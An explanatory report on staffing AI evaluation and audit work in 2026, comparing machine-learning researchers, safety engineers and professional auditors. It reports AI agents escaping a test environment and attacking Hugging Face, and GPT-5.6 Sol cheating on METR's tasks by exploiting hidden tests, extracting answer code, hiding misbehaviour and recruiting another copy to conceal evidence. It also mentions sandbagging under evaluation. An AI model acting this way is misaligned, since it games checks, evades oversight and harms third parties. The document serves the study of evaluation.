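# Recruiting AI auditors and evaluators from other safety fields

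## What AI auditors and evaluators do and why they are in short supply

AI evaluators and auditors check whether advanced AI systems and the companies that build them are safe, usually from outside those companies. Most of their work deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at the time. An evaluator tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well safeguards restrain it. An auditor compares a company's claims and practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Until 2026 the field was small, and nonprofits did most of the work with the companies' consent. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By the end of September two American states had passed laws on outside checks, European officials could fine model developers, and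 the largest American AI companies had promised to give outsiders access. These changes require many more qualified people than now exist. Recruits could come from machine-learning research, from older safety fields such as aviation and nuclear power, or from professional auditing and inspection.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection and investigation

A company might be about to release a model that its own staff suspect can break into computer networks. Under the company's published policy, a model that exceeds a set level of hacking ability must stay in-house until certain safeguards work.

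An evaluator might get access to a model for two weeks, set it hacking tasks of rising difficulty and report how far it gets. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, because poor tools or clumsy instructions make a model look weaker than it is. The evaluator does not have to judge whether the company has kept to its policy. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did this kind of work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research (METR, 2026). It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

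An audit starts from the company's policy. The auditor reads the threshold, asks for the test results and the minutes of the release decision, checks whether the promised safeguards were running at release, and decides whether the company met its commitment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is close to this kind of audit. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

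Inspection adds legal force because inspectors are officials who can enter, demand evidence and start enforcement. The imagined company cannot decline the visit or dictate its terms. Voluntary reviews lack that force, even when they are thorough. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it had data on training and unreleased models and interviewed staff. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

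Incident investigators work backwards from a failure. If the company's model, running as an agent, gets out of its test environment and into a stranger's server, they secure the logs, reconstruct the sequence of events, interview the engineers and work out which safeguards failed. METR's *Featured Research* includes a real case, the "brief independent investigation" of 26 August into the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents took part over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor contributed to the inquiry, CNBC reported, and METR took no payment.

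### Which skill for which task

The fullest attempt to match these tasks to skills, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), predates the rush of 2026. It compares nine auditing regimes in fields including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and accounting to work out what a regime for advanced AI would need. It uses "audit" broadly, to include evaluation and inspection. It divides the work into governance, security and model audits, and divides model audits into benchmarks, adversarial tests and studies of systemic impact.

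| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Matching skill |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Risk management, quality management, data practices, lines of responsibility | Compliance auditing |
| Security | Defences against theft or misuse of the company's technology and data | Security practice |
| Benchmarks | The model's scores on set tasks | Machine-learning engineering |
| Adversarial tests | Dangerous abilities or outputs that testers try to draw out of the model, sometimes by studying its internal workings | Knowledge of the hazard, together with machine learning |
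| Systemic impact | Effects on users and on society | Social science |

Machine learning appears in two of the five rows. An agency that hired only machine-learning researchers would have nobody suited to check a company's chain of responsibility or its security. One that hired only compliance auditors could not run the adversarial tests, which bear most directly on biological weapons and cyberattack. The matching is based on input from practitioners and gives one example of a skill for each kind of work. It is a sensible first division of labour, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing how well people from different backgrounds perform.

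Even the work in a single row can take several people. Stein and colleagues split every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A benchmark audit for biological risk needs someone who knows the hazard to help choose the questions, an engineer to get the model and the test software to work together, and someone to decide whether the scores call for further tests or a change to the model. The range of subjects has also grown. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines for policymakers from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. They want evaluation teams to draw on experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and audits to also look at incentives inside the company.

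All these jobs draw on two abilities, domain depth and enforcement skill. Domain depth is detailed knowledge of the technology or hazard being inspected. Enforcement skill is the ability to gather evidence that withstands challenge, question people, resist pressure and get faults corrected.

Even an evaluation task that needs mostly domain expertise can require some knowledge of machine learning. If the imagined company's model fails all the hardest hacking tasks, it may have reached its limit, the evaluator may have given it poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have begun to cheat more and to learn when they are under evaluation, which makes the last explanation a real concern. A skilled inspector with no grounding in machine learning would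 have little means of telling which explanation was right.

Suppose an employee says privately that managers saw a safeguard fail a week before release and went ahead anyway. Somebody has to secure the test record before anyone alters it, question the managers separately, protect the employee and write a finding that would survive a challenge in court. Hardly any of that depends on how a neural network works. Such a case is plausible. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, evaluators who depend on candid conversations with staff would have to work in that atmosphere.

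### The laws and pledges of 2026

Illinois acted first, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In Stein and colleagues' terms, this is mainly governance work, and compliance auditors could do much of it. The stated condition is that the auditor be independent of the developer, which does not guarantee competence in AI.

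Europe needs officials as well as private auditors. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the office can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, ask a provider to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so it needs people who can argue with a company's engineers as well as people who can build a legal case for a fine. According to MINT Research, signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give "qualified independent evaluators" adequate access, information and time.

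California has gone furthest towards treating the work as a profession. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. He also convened a group of experts to advise on whether developers of the most powerful systems must have evaluators embedded in their offices, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. The state had therefore not settled what registered auditors must be able to do when it passed the registry law. The group's recommendations were due in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

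The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. At the White House on 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could meet that pledge by hiring either an accounting firm to review its paperwork or a laboratory to attack its models, and the two would employ quite different people.

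The companies' own pledges require more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment (roughly, whether a model does as its developers intend) of finished models and of the training process. The job combines audit, investigation and some of the hardest model testing. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to do the work and is paying for it itself. According to CNBC, Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

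OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge the same day, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, all of which are research jobs. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

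Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics carried the report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. If Von Arx is right, the programme currently has little use for people whose main skill is interviewing.

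### Too few people

Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated to NPR that there are a few dozen organisations worldwide to meet this demand. METR is one of the best known, and it is small. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described a staff of 30 in April 2026. CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time employees in October, and in late November METR listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership.

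METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was a lack of talent rather than funds. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which reports on the interview, adds that METR then had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A job-board copy of METR's advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists base pay of $250,000 to $450,000, far above public-sector pay scales, with more for exceptional candidates.

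Part of the difficulty is the kind of candidate METR seeks. METR's *Careers* lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and describes a hiring process that can include a coding screen, take-home tests, technical interviews and a paid trial of about two days. This selects for people AI companies also want. A nuclear inspector with twenty years of site visits might well fail the coding screen, and whether rejecting that inspector would be a loss depends on the task.

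The same few dozen people are repeatedly called on for this work. In the second half of 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, spent eleven weeks on the Anthropic assessment, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and took on two assessments at OpenAI. It also has a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check even on Anthropic alone, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Recruitment could solve the staffing problem but not the lack of independent authority.

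Estimates of how many auditors would be enough are still guesswork. Stein and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence on a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, METR's listed technical staff could cover two threats at once. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff if it examined models directly. They reached that figure by scaling the workforces of other American regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion, its size in the United States in 2024, so a bigger industry would need more staff. They call the figure a rough first approximation.

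Commercial evaluators are growing faster. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight to roughly 30 employees in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Accenture can draw on a far larger workforce than any nonprofit in the field. But industry benchmarks are the most standardised part of model testing, and growth there does not by itself produce people who can uncover hidden behaviour in models.

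An article in Fortune (2026) disputes that people are the bottleneck. It argues that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the major audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. Short testing periods give this argument some support. According to NPR, SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, although a voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. More staff could only partly have made up for the lack of time. However, the organizations Fortune lists have different kinds of expertise. A legal duty to commission audits would quickly draw in the security and accounting firms, which can already do governance and security work. It would do less to fill the vacancies at METR, which had stayed open despite high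 pay and ample funds. And if testing moves from the last days before release into the months of training, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research urges in Axios, testers will spend longer on each model.

There are three main proposals for whom to hire. One is to recruit machine-learning researchers and specialists in particular threats, because only they can tell whether a test result means what it appears to mean. Another is to recruit safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power and rail, who have spent their careers looking for ways complex systems can fail and arguing over when they are safe enough to run. The third is to hire professional auditors, inspectors and investigators, who know how to get evidence from a reluctant company and make it fix the problems they find.

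## The case for hiring machine-learning researchers and threat specialists

Supporters of hiring machine-learning researchers argue that tests of AI models can easily mislead. A tester who cannot draw out a dangerous ability will report that the model lacks it, and someone who does not know how developers train models can misread even an accurate score. Tests also go out of date within months, so an organisation needs people who can invent new ones as well as run the old ones. The same argument supports hiring threat specialists, because few machine-learning researchers know enough about a field such as biology to tell a workable laboratory method from one that only sounds right.

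### Elicitation

When a model fails a test, the result shows only that it failed under those conditions. Elicitation is the attempt to rule out the conditions as the cause of the failure. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code of practice (2025) sets the aim of measuring the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists the main methods. A tester might apply them in roughly this order to a model that has just failed a hacking task:

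1. Get past the safeguards. A refusal gives no information about ability, so the tester looks for a way round the developer's restrictions.
2. Rewrite the instructions and adjust settings such as "temperature", which governs how varied the model's answers are.
3. Build scaffolding, meaning software around the model that lets it use files or the internet, feeds the results back to it and prompts it to continue.
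4. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.

After each change, the tester reruns the task and reads the record of the attempt to see why the model still fails. These changes can greatly affect the score. For example, a hypothetical test might have ten hacking tasks, five easier and five harder.

| Set-up | Chance of solving each easier task | Chance of solving each harder task | Expected score |
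|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, one attempt | 20% | 0% | 1 out of 10 |
| Command line and error messages, one attempt | 60% | 10% | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Same tools, five attempts | 99% | 41% | 7 out of 10 |

The model is the same in all three rows. If the developer's policy called for extra safeguards at a score of 5, only the last set-up would trigger them. The last row assumes that attempts are independent, so the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain from extra attempts would usually be smaller.

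Whether five attempts are a fair test depends on the threat. A hacker can see at once which attempt opened the server, but a novice trying to make a toxin has no easy way of telling which of five recipes is correct. A best-of-five score may therefore overstate the help the model gives the novice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions developers reporting such scores in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under the EU code, elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, so a tester has to know something about attackers as well as models.

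Testers can also overestimate a model's capabilities if they tune the prompts and scaffolding on the same tasks they later use to score it. The AI Security Institute guards against this by keeping separate tasks for elicitation and testing, a standard practice that anyone trained in machine learning would follow by habit. Even so, the institute acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a determined user might.

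### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model can keep running, a common confusion that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) clears up. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

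The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A tester who checked only the final answers could easily have recorded such attempts as successes.

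METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer describes this as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and credits Sol with solving problems whose answers it had looked up. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), and METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

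METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

Finding the exploits took technical knowledge, as did recognising that the tester's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. The exploits are also evidence of what a model can do, since one that can get around a test's rules may be able to break into other systems. However, a good financial auditor with no background in AI would have asked whether METR fixed its scoring rule in advance, and would have wanted to check the benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. Machine-learning experts produced the three numbers and described their weaknesses candidly, but their expertise could not settle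 which number was right.

Knowledge of training mattered more when METR interpreted Sol's behaviour. The model's overt faults included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found the visibility of these faults reassuring. OpenAI refrains from training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to leave them out while still acting on them. For the same reason, METR might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to evade detection, whereas an inspector used to counting defects would probably take a clean record as good news.

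METR's interpretation could be wrong, and METR says that pre-release testing cannot settle the question without deep access to a company's internal systems. But an evaluator has to know how training shapes behaviour to notice the question at all.

### Tests that go out of date

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Seven months later, the lowest of the three estimates for Sol was about four times as long. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR describes the suite as "close to saturation", meaning the best models will soon succeed at nearly everything in it. METR expected to run a replacement over the following 6 to 18 months.

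A saturated test still produces scores, and someone who had only learned to run it might keep reporting them. A model that has already passed a test can also become more dangerous without the developer changing it. The AI Security Institute notes that new agent software, or a new way around safeguards, can let users draw out abilities that earlier testers missed. Evaluators have to follow the research closely enough to know when an old result no longer holds.

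This argument also counts against former researchers. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Some teams at frontier companies reported that their processes had "completely changed" in three years as AI took over more of the coding. A doctorate from before that change is weaker evidence of current skill than recent work with models. Good researchers would also gradually lose their skills if an inspectorate gave them only site visits and paperwork.

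### What biologists and security experts add

Risk-area specialists help decide what to test. The AI Security Institute builds its evaluations around specific pathways from an ability to a harm, such as how coding skill could help someone attack critical infrastructure. Mapping a pathway takes someone who knows where real attackers get stuck. The institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that scores low in one area may still be harmful in others. A security specialist can identify the areas that a test has left out.

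Domain experts also write the marking guides for open-ended questions. An AI model uses the guides to mark answers at scale, and the institute calibrates this automatic marker against scores from human experts. Specialists then question the model being tested themselves. In some sessions they follow a set scenario step by step, such as the stages of a particular crime. In others they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them get.

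Many of the most serious abilities are too dangerous to test directly. Testers cannot responsibly let a novice try to release a pathogen with a model's help, so they choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Whether success at that task implies success at the real one is a biological question, so a machine-learning researcher could run the test perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

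Machine-learning researchers and threat specialists need to work side by side because each can misinterpret results that the other would know to question. Suppose a model gives a laboratory protocol with a fatal error in the fourth step. A biologist spots the error and might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. A machine-learning researcher would check whether a safeguard had distorted the answer, whether the model had run out of room to reason, or whether it showed signs of deliberately underperforming, and would then try again. The second protocol might be correct on paper. The biologist would then have to decide whether a novice could carry it out, or whether the hard part was a manual skill that the test didn't measure. If the biologist had handed over a list of questions and left, the team would have missed both corrections.

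### What employers and the EU code ask for

METR used to recruit mainly for research experience. In a 2024 notice, reposted by Xodarap (2024) in *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, METR said the main bottleneck for its tests of whether AI could speed up AI research was finding people with substantial experience of machine-learning research and development. In another early advertisement, it required applicants to have played a major role in at least one machine-learning research project and treated knowledge of cybersecurity or fraud as a bonus.

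METR's more recent hiring criteria are broader. In March 2026 METR (2026) was hiring mostly for a team that runs evaluations, and wanted research execution and software engineering more than research science. Applicants still had to know how projects in frontier machine learning succeed and fail. METR's later advertisement for evaluation staff requires strong software engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in a transcript, while research judgement is only "nice to have". METR also sought an engineer to run its cloud systems, asking for at least eight years of relevant experience and treating familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. It judges research candidates primarily through work tests, which gives a capable outsider without a doctorate some chance.

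Even the best-known evaluator fills some technical posts with people who are not researchers. Much of the work is careful engineering, and there are far more software engineers than people who have trained frontier models.

The UK's AI Security Institute hires threat specialists directly. When it advertised for a *Cyber Security researcher*, it looked for people active in the security community who had software skills in areas such as network engineering or the analysis of compiled programs. The post required at least four days a week for at least two years. The institute has also advertised for a chemical and biological specialist under the title *Research Scientist*. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and adds a "technical talent allowance" to their pay, but candidates for non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules. A foreign safety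 investigator whom the institute classed as non-technical could therefore be harder to hire than a foreign programmer.

Less is known about where existing evaluators come from. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of this part of the EU code say the UK institute recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attribute this to in-house head-hunters who travelled to California, unusually high pay for government and a much faster hiring process. METR's staff include former AI company researchers, people from university safety groups and grantmaking, and at least one person hired straight after a first degree. Few had previously held a full-time technical job in AI safety.

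In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Twelve gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Readers of published evaluations therefore have little basis for comparing researchers' work with that of people from other professions.

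The EU code comes closest to an official job description. Under its appendix on evaluation teams, signatories must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The European Commission gives three indicative qualifications, any one of which can suffice:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
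- having designed a method of evaluating models for that risk which is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, where the field is new, equivalent study or work in a field with "directly transferable knowledge".

The reference to transferable knowledge leaves room for people from other safety fields, though signatories would have to judge how far it extends. The appendix on independent external evaluators is stricter. It requires significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. Neither appendix lists experience in auditing, interviewing or investigating as a qualification. Those qualifications make sense for a team that only tests models, but they would be a poor specification for an inspectorate.

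The code also lets a company go ahead without a qualified outsider if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A strict standard can therefore result in no external evaluation, which is a reason to train more people to meet it.

### Skills that research does not teach

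The main objection to this recruitment plan is that research teaches little about how to enforce rules on a reluctant company. Researchers generally work with data they collected themselves or received from willing colleagues. METR does not claim that its model tests are inspections. OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions on Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

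A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, complains that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's premises, using datasets that OpenAI had assembled. The post also says that METR took three weeks to notice that someone had used a stolen access key to spend about $600,000 of METR's credits. That security lapse does not prove that METR investigates badly. The complaint about the datasets is stronger, because whoever selects the evidence can influence the findings, and a forensic investigator would normally want to collect it independently.

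Supporters of hiring researchers can answer that an organisation can also hire people who already have these skills, as METR is trying to do. In its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR seeks people who have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and know how to acquire and preserve evidence. They would spend up to several weeks at a time inside an AI company, probably with one to four colleagues. They must also understand frontier model training and deployment well enough to reason about root causes. METR welcomes, but does not require, experience of formal investigations like those run by the American boards for transport and chemical accidents. The top of the salary range is higher than for METR's evaluation staff.

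The advertisement supports the reply only in part. If METR needs professional investigators, researchers alone are not enough, and the dispute becomes about how many of each to hire and who should lead. METR also asks for both skills in one person, which leaves a much smaller pool of candidates than pairing an investigator with a researcher would. The required skills mostly concern logs, networks and software and do not include interviewing, although a company's worst failures may be decisions that left little trace in any log.

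Teaching researchers the missing skills would be cheaper than competing for investigators, but it might be slow. In its interviews, MATS Research found a similar gap in policy work, where technically strong candidates often did not understand how government institutions operate. Employers described much of that knowledge as tacit and thought people acquire it through placements and mentors, not by reading. MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and knowing how a legislature works is different from knowing how to inspect a company. Still, researchers probably could not learn to handle an evasive executive from a manual. A short course would be similarly unlikely to turn inspectors into machine-learning experts.

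### The scarcity of senior people

The MATS interviews point to a more practical problem for the plan. Many talented junior researchers are entering AI safety, but organisations cannot absorb them, even when money is available, because they have too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before quality falls. This helps explain why METR had unfilled posts despite ample funds. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but could not get approval for the posts.

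Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust, and give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. This is understandable when a bad hire uses up scarce time, but it works against recruits from other fields, however able, because nobody in AI safety can vouch for them. Some employers suggested a four-week work trial as a remedy, which could screen four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. Others thought three months was already too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

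AI tools are unlikely to remove the bottleneck soon. The people MATS interviewed expected these tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and to make experienced engineers more valuable because they can spot bad AI-written code that juniors often accept uncritically. If that forecast is right, there will be fewer of the jobs in which evaluators now learn the trade, just as governments need more senior evaluators. MATS has an interest in the matter because it trains people for these jobs, and it describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

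Governments that want experienced evaluators quickly therefore have to head-hunt from AI companies, as the UK institute does. Head-hunting can staff one agency well, but it raises questions about independence and does not increase the total number of senior people available.

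## The case for hiring from aviation, nuclear power and rail

Airlines, nuclear plants and railways employ engineers to work out how a complicated operation could kill people and how to prevent it. Supporters of hiring them to oversee AI argue that a faulty part is often only the last step in an accident. Earlier steps can include a rushed schedule, a budget cut, confusion over who was responsible, or a warning that never reached anyone with the power to act. Unlike most machine-learning researchers, safety engineers routinely look for these problems. There are also far more safety engineers than AI evaluators, so hiring them could ease the shortage of senior staff.

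### Safety as a property of the whole operation

Most of the theory comes from Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and a pioneer of "system safety", the practice of looking for hazards across a whole operation, including its machines, software, staff, managers and rules. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied her lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The second paper is a reply to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical ways to reduce them.

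Dobbe complains that people who work on AI safety confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its designers meant it to do, and testers can measure that by examining the component alone. Safety also depends on how the component interacts with everything around it. A face-recognition system could work perfectly and still help its owner persecute a minority. A weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. By this reasoning, a tester who finds that a model rarely gives harmful answers has not shown that it is safe to use.

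Safety engineers also distinguish between what a system is for and what it must never do. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers blur the two when they treat "alignment" with human intentions as safety. In her example, an ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is to move into the correct lane before a turn. A car could meet it by cutting in front of a motorcyclist. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. A tester who knew only the designers' intention would have no reason to check how the lane change affected other road users.

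The argument about organisations draws on past disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and similar catastrophes, which are commonly seen as freak events, but that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. A rubber seal failed on Challenger in cold weather. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew this could happen, but the knowledge was scattered across many teams and the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues want AI companies to create senior posts for safety staff and to reward "curmudgeons", their word for relentlessly critical thinkers.

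Suppose the imagined company's agent escaped its test environment through an internet connection that engineers had opened for a software update. A machine-learning researcher would ask why the model looked for a way out and whether it would do so again. A safety engineer would ask who approved the connection, who was supposed to close it, why the alarm went to someone who was off duty, and whether the launch date had made people reluctant to stop the test. If the company only retrained the model, these organizational faults would remain when it tested the next one.

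Older industries already inspect for such faults. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, note that American aviation officials assess how a company's employees see its safety culture, and that nuclear oversight covers culture as well as individual safeguards. In crewed spaceflight, some managers gave junior decision-makers more power to veto a step if they noticed a problem. Manheim and colleagues want AI audits to start with the company's structure, governance and commitments, and to continue through training and after release. Someone who has assessed safety culture at an airline could probably do the same at an AI company with few changes, if the staff felt free to answer honestly.

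This school of thought can also overlook risks that come from how models behave. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and regard worry about hypothetical future systems as a distraction from harms that arise in real organisations. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them, since a company had set up the test and failed to contain it. But the agents' behaviour also contributed, and an inspector who thought of a model as just another component might not examine that behaviour closely enough. A recruit who considered METR's and Apollo Research's tests of model behaviour pointless would be a poor choice to supervise those tests.

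### How large the pool is

The claim about numbers is plausible, although it rests more on the size of the older industries than on any count of suitable candidates. Britain's railway safety regulator had 180 inspectors when the government reorganised it in 2009, about seven times the technical staff that METR listed in November 2026. That figure covers one mode of transport in one country and excludes the safety engineers who work for train operators and track maintenance companies.

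Not all of these people would suit the job. Khlaaf warns that methods from hardware safety assume random failures. A valve or a relay wears out, and engineers can measure how often. Software usually fails because of a design fault, which may go unnoticed for years until certain conditions trigger it. Counting failed parts would not reveal such a fault, and Khlaaf considers these methods unsuitable for machine-learning models as well. An AI regulator should therefore prefer an engineer who has worked on railway signalling software or flight controls to one who has spent a career calculating how long pumps last. The pool of suitable candidates is smaller than the total number of safety engineers, but still large by the standards of AI evaluation.

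Most of these engineers have jobs that protect passengers or people who live near reactors. Recruiting a few dozen of them from several countries to an AI regulator would have little effect on their industries. Recruiting many more could leave those industries short of safety staff, and the risk of death there is better established than it is in AI.

### What people at AI companies made of safety engineering

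Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence on how safety engineering fits machine learning. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, they interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems, such as a chatbot treating people from poorer districts worse. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering.

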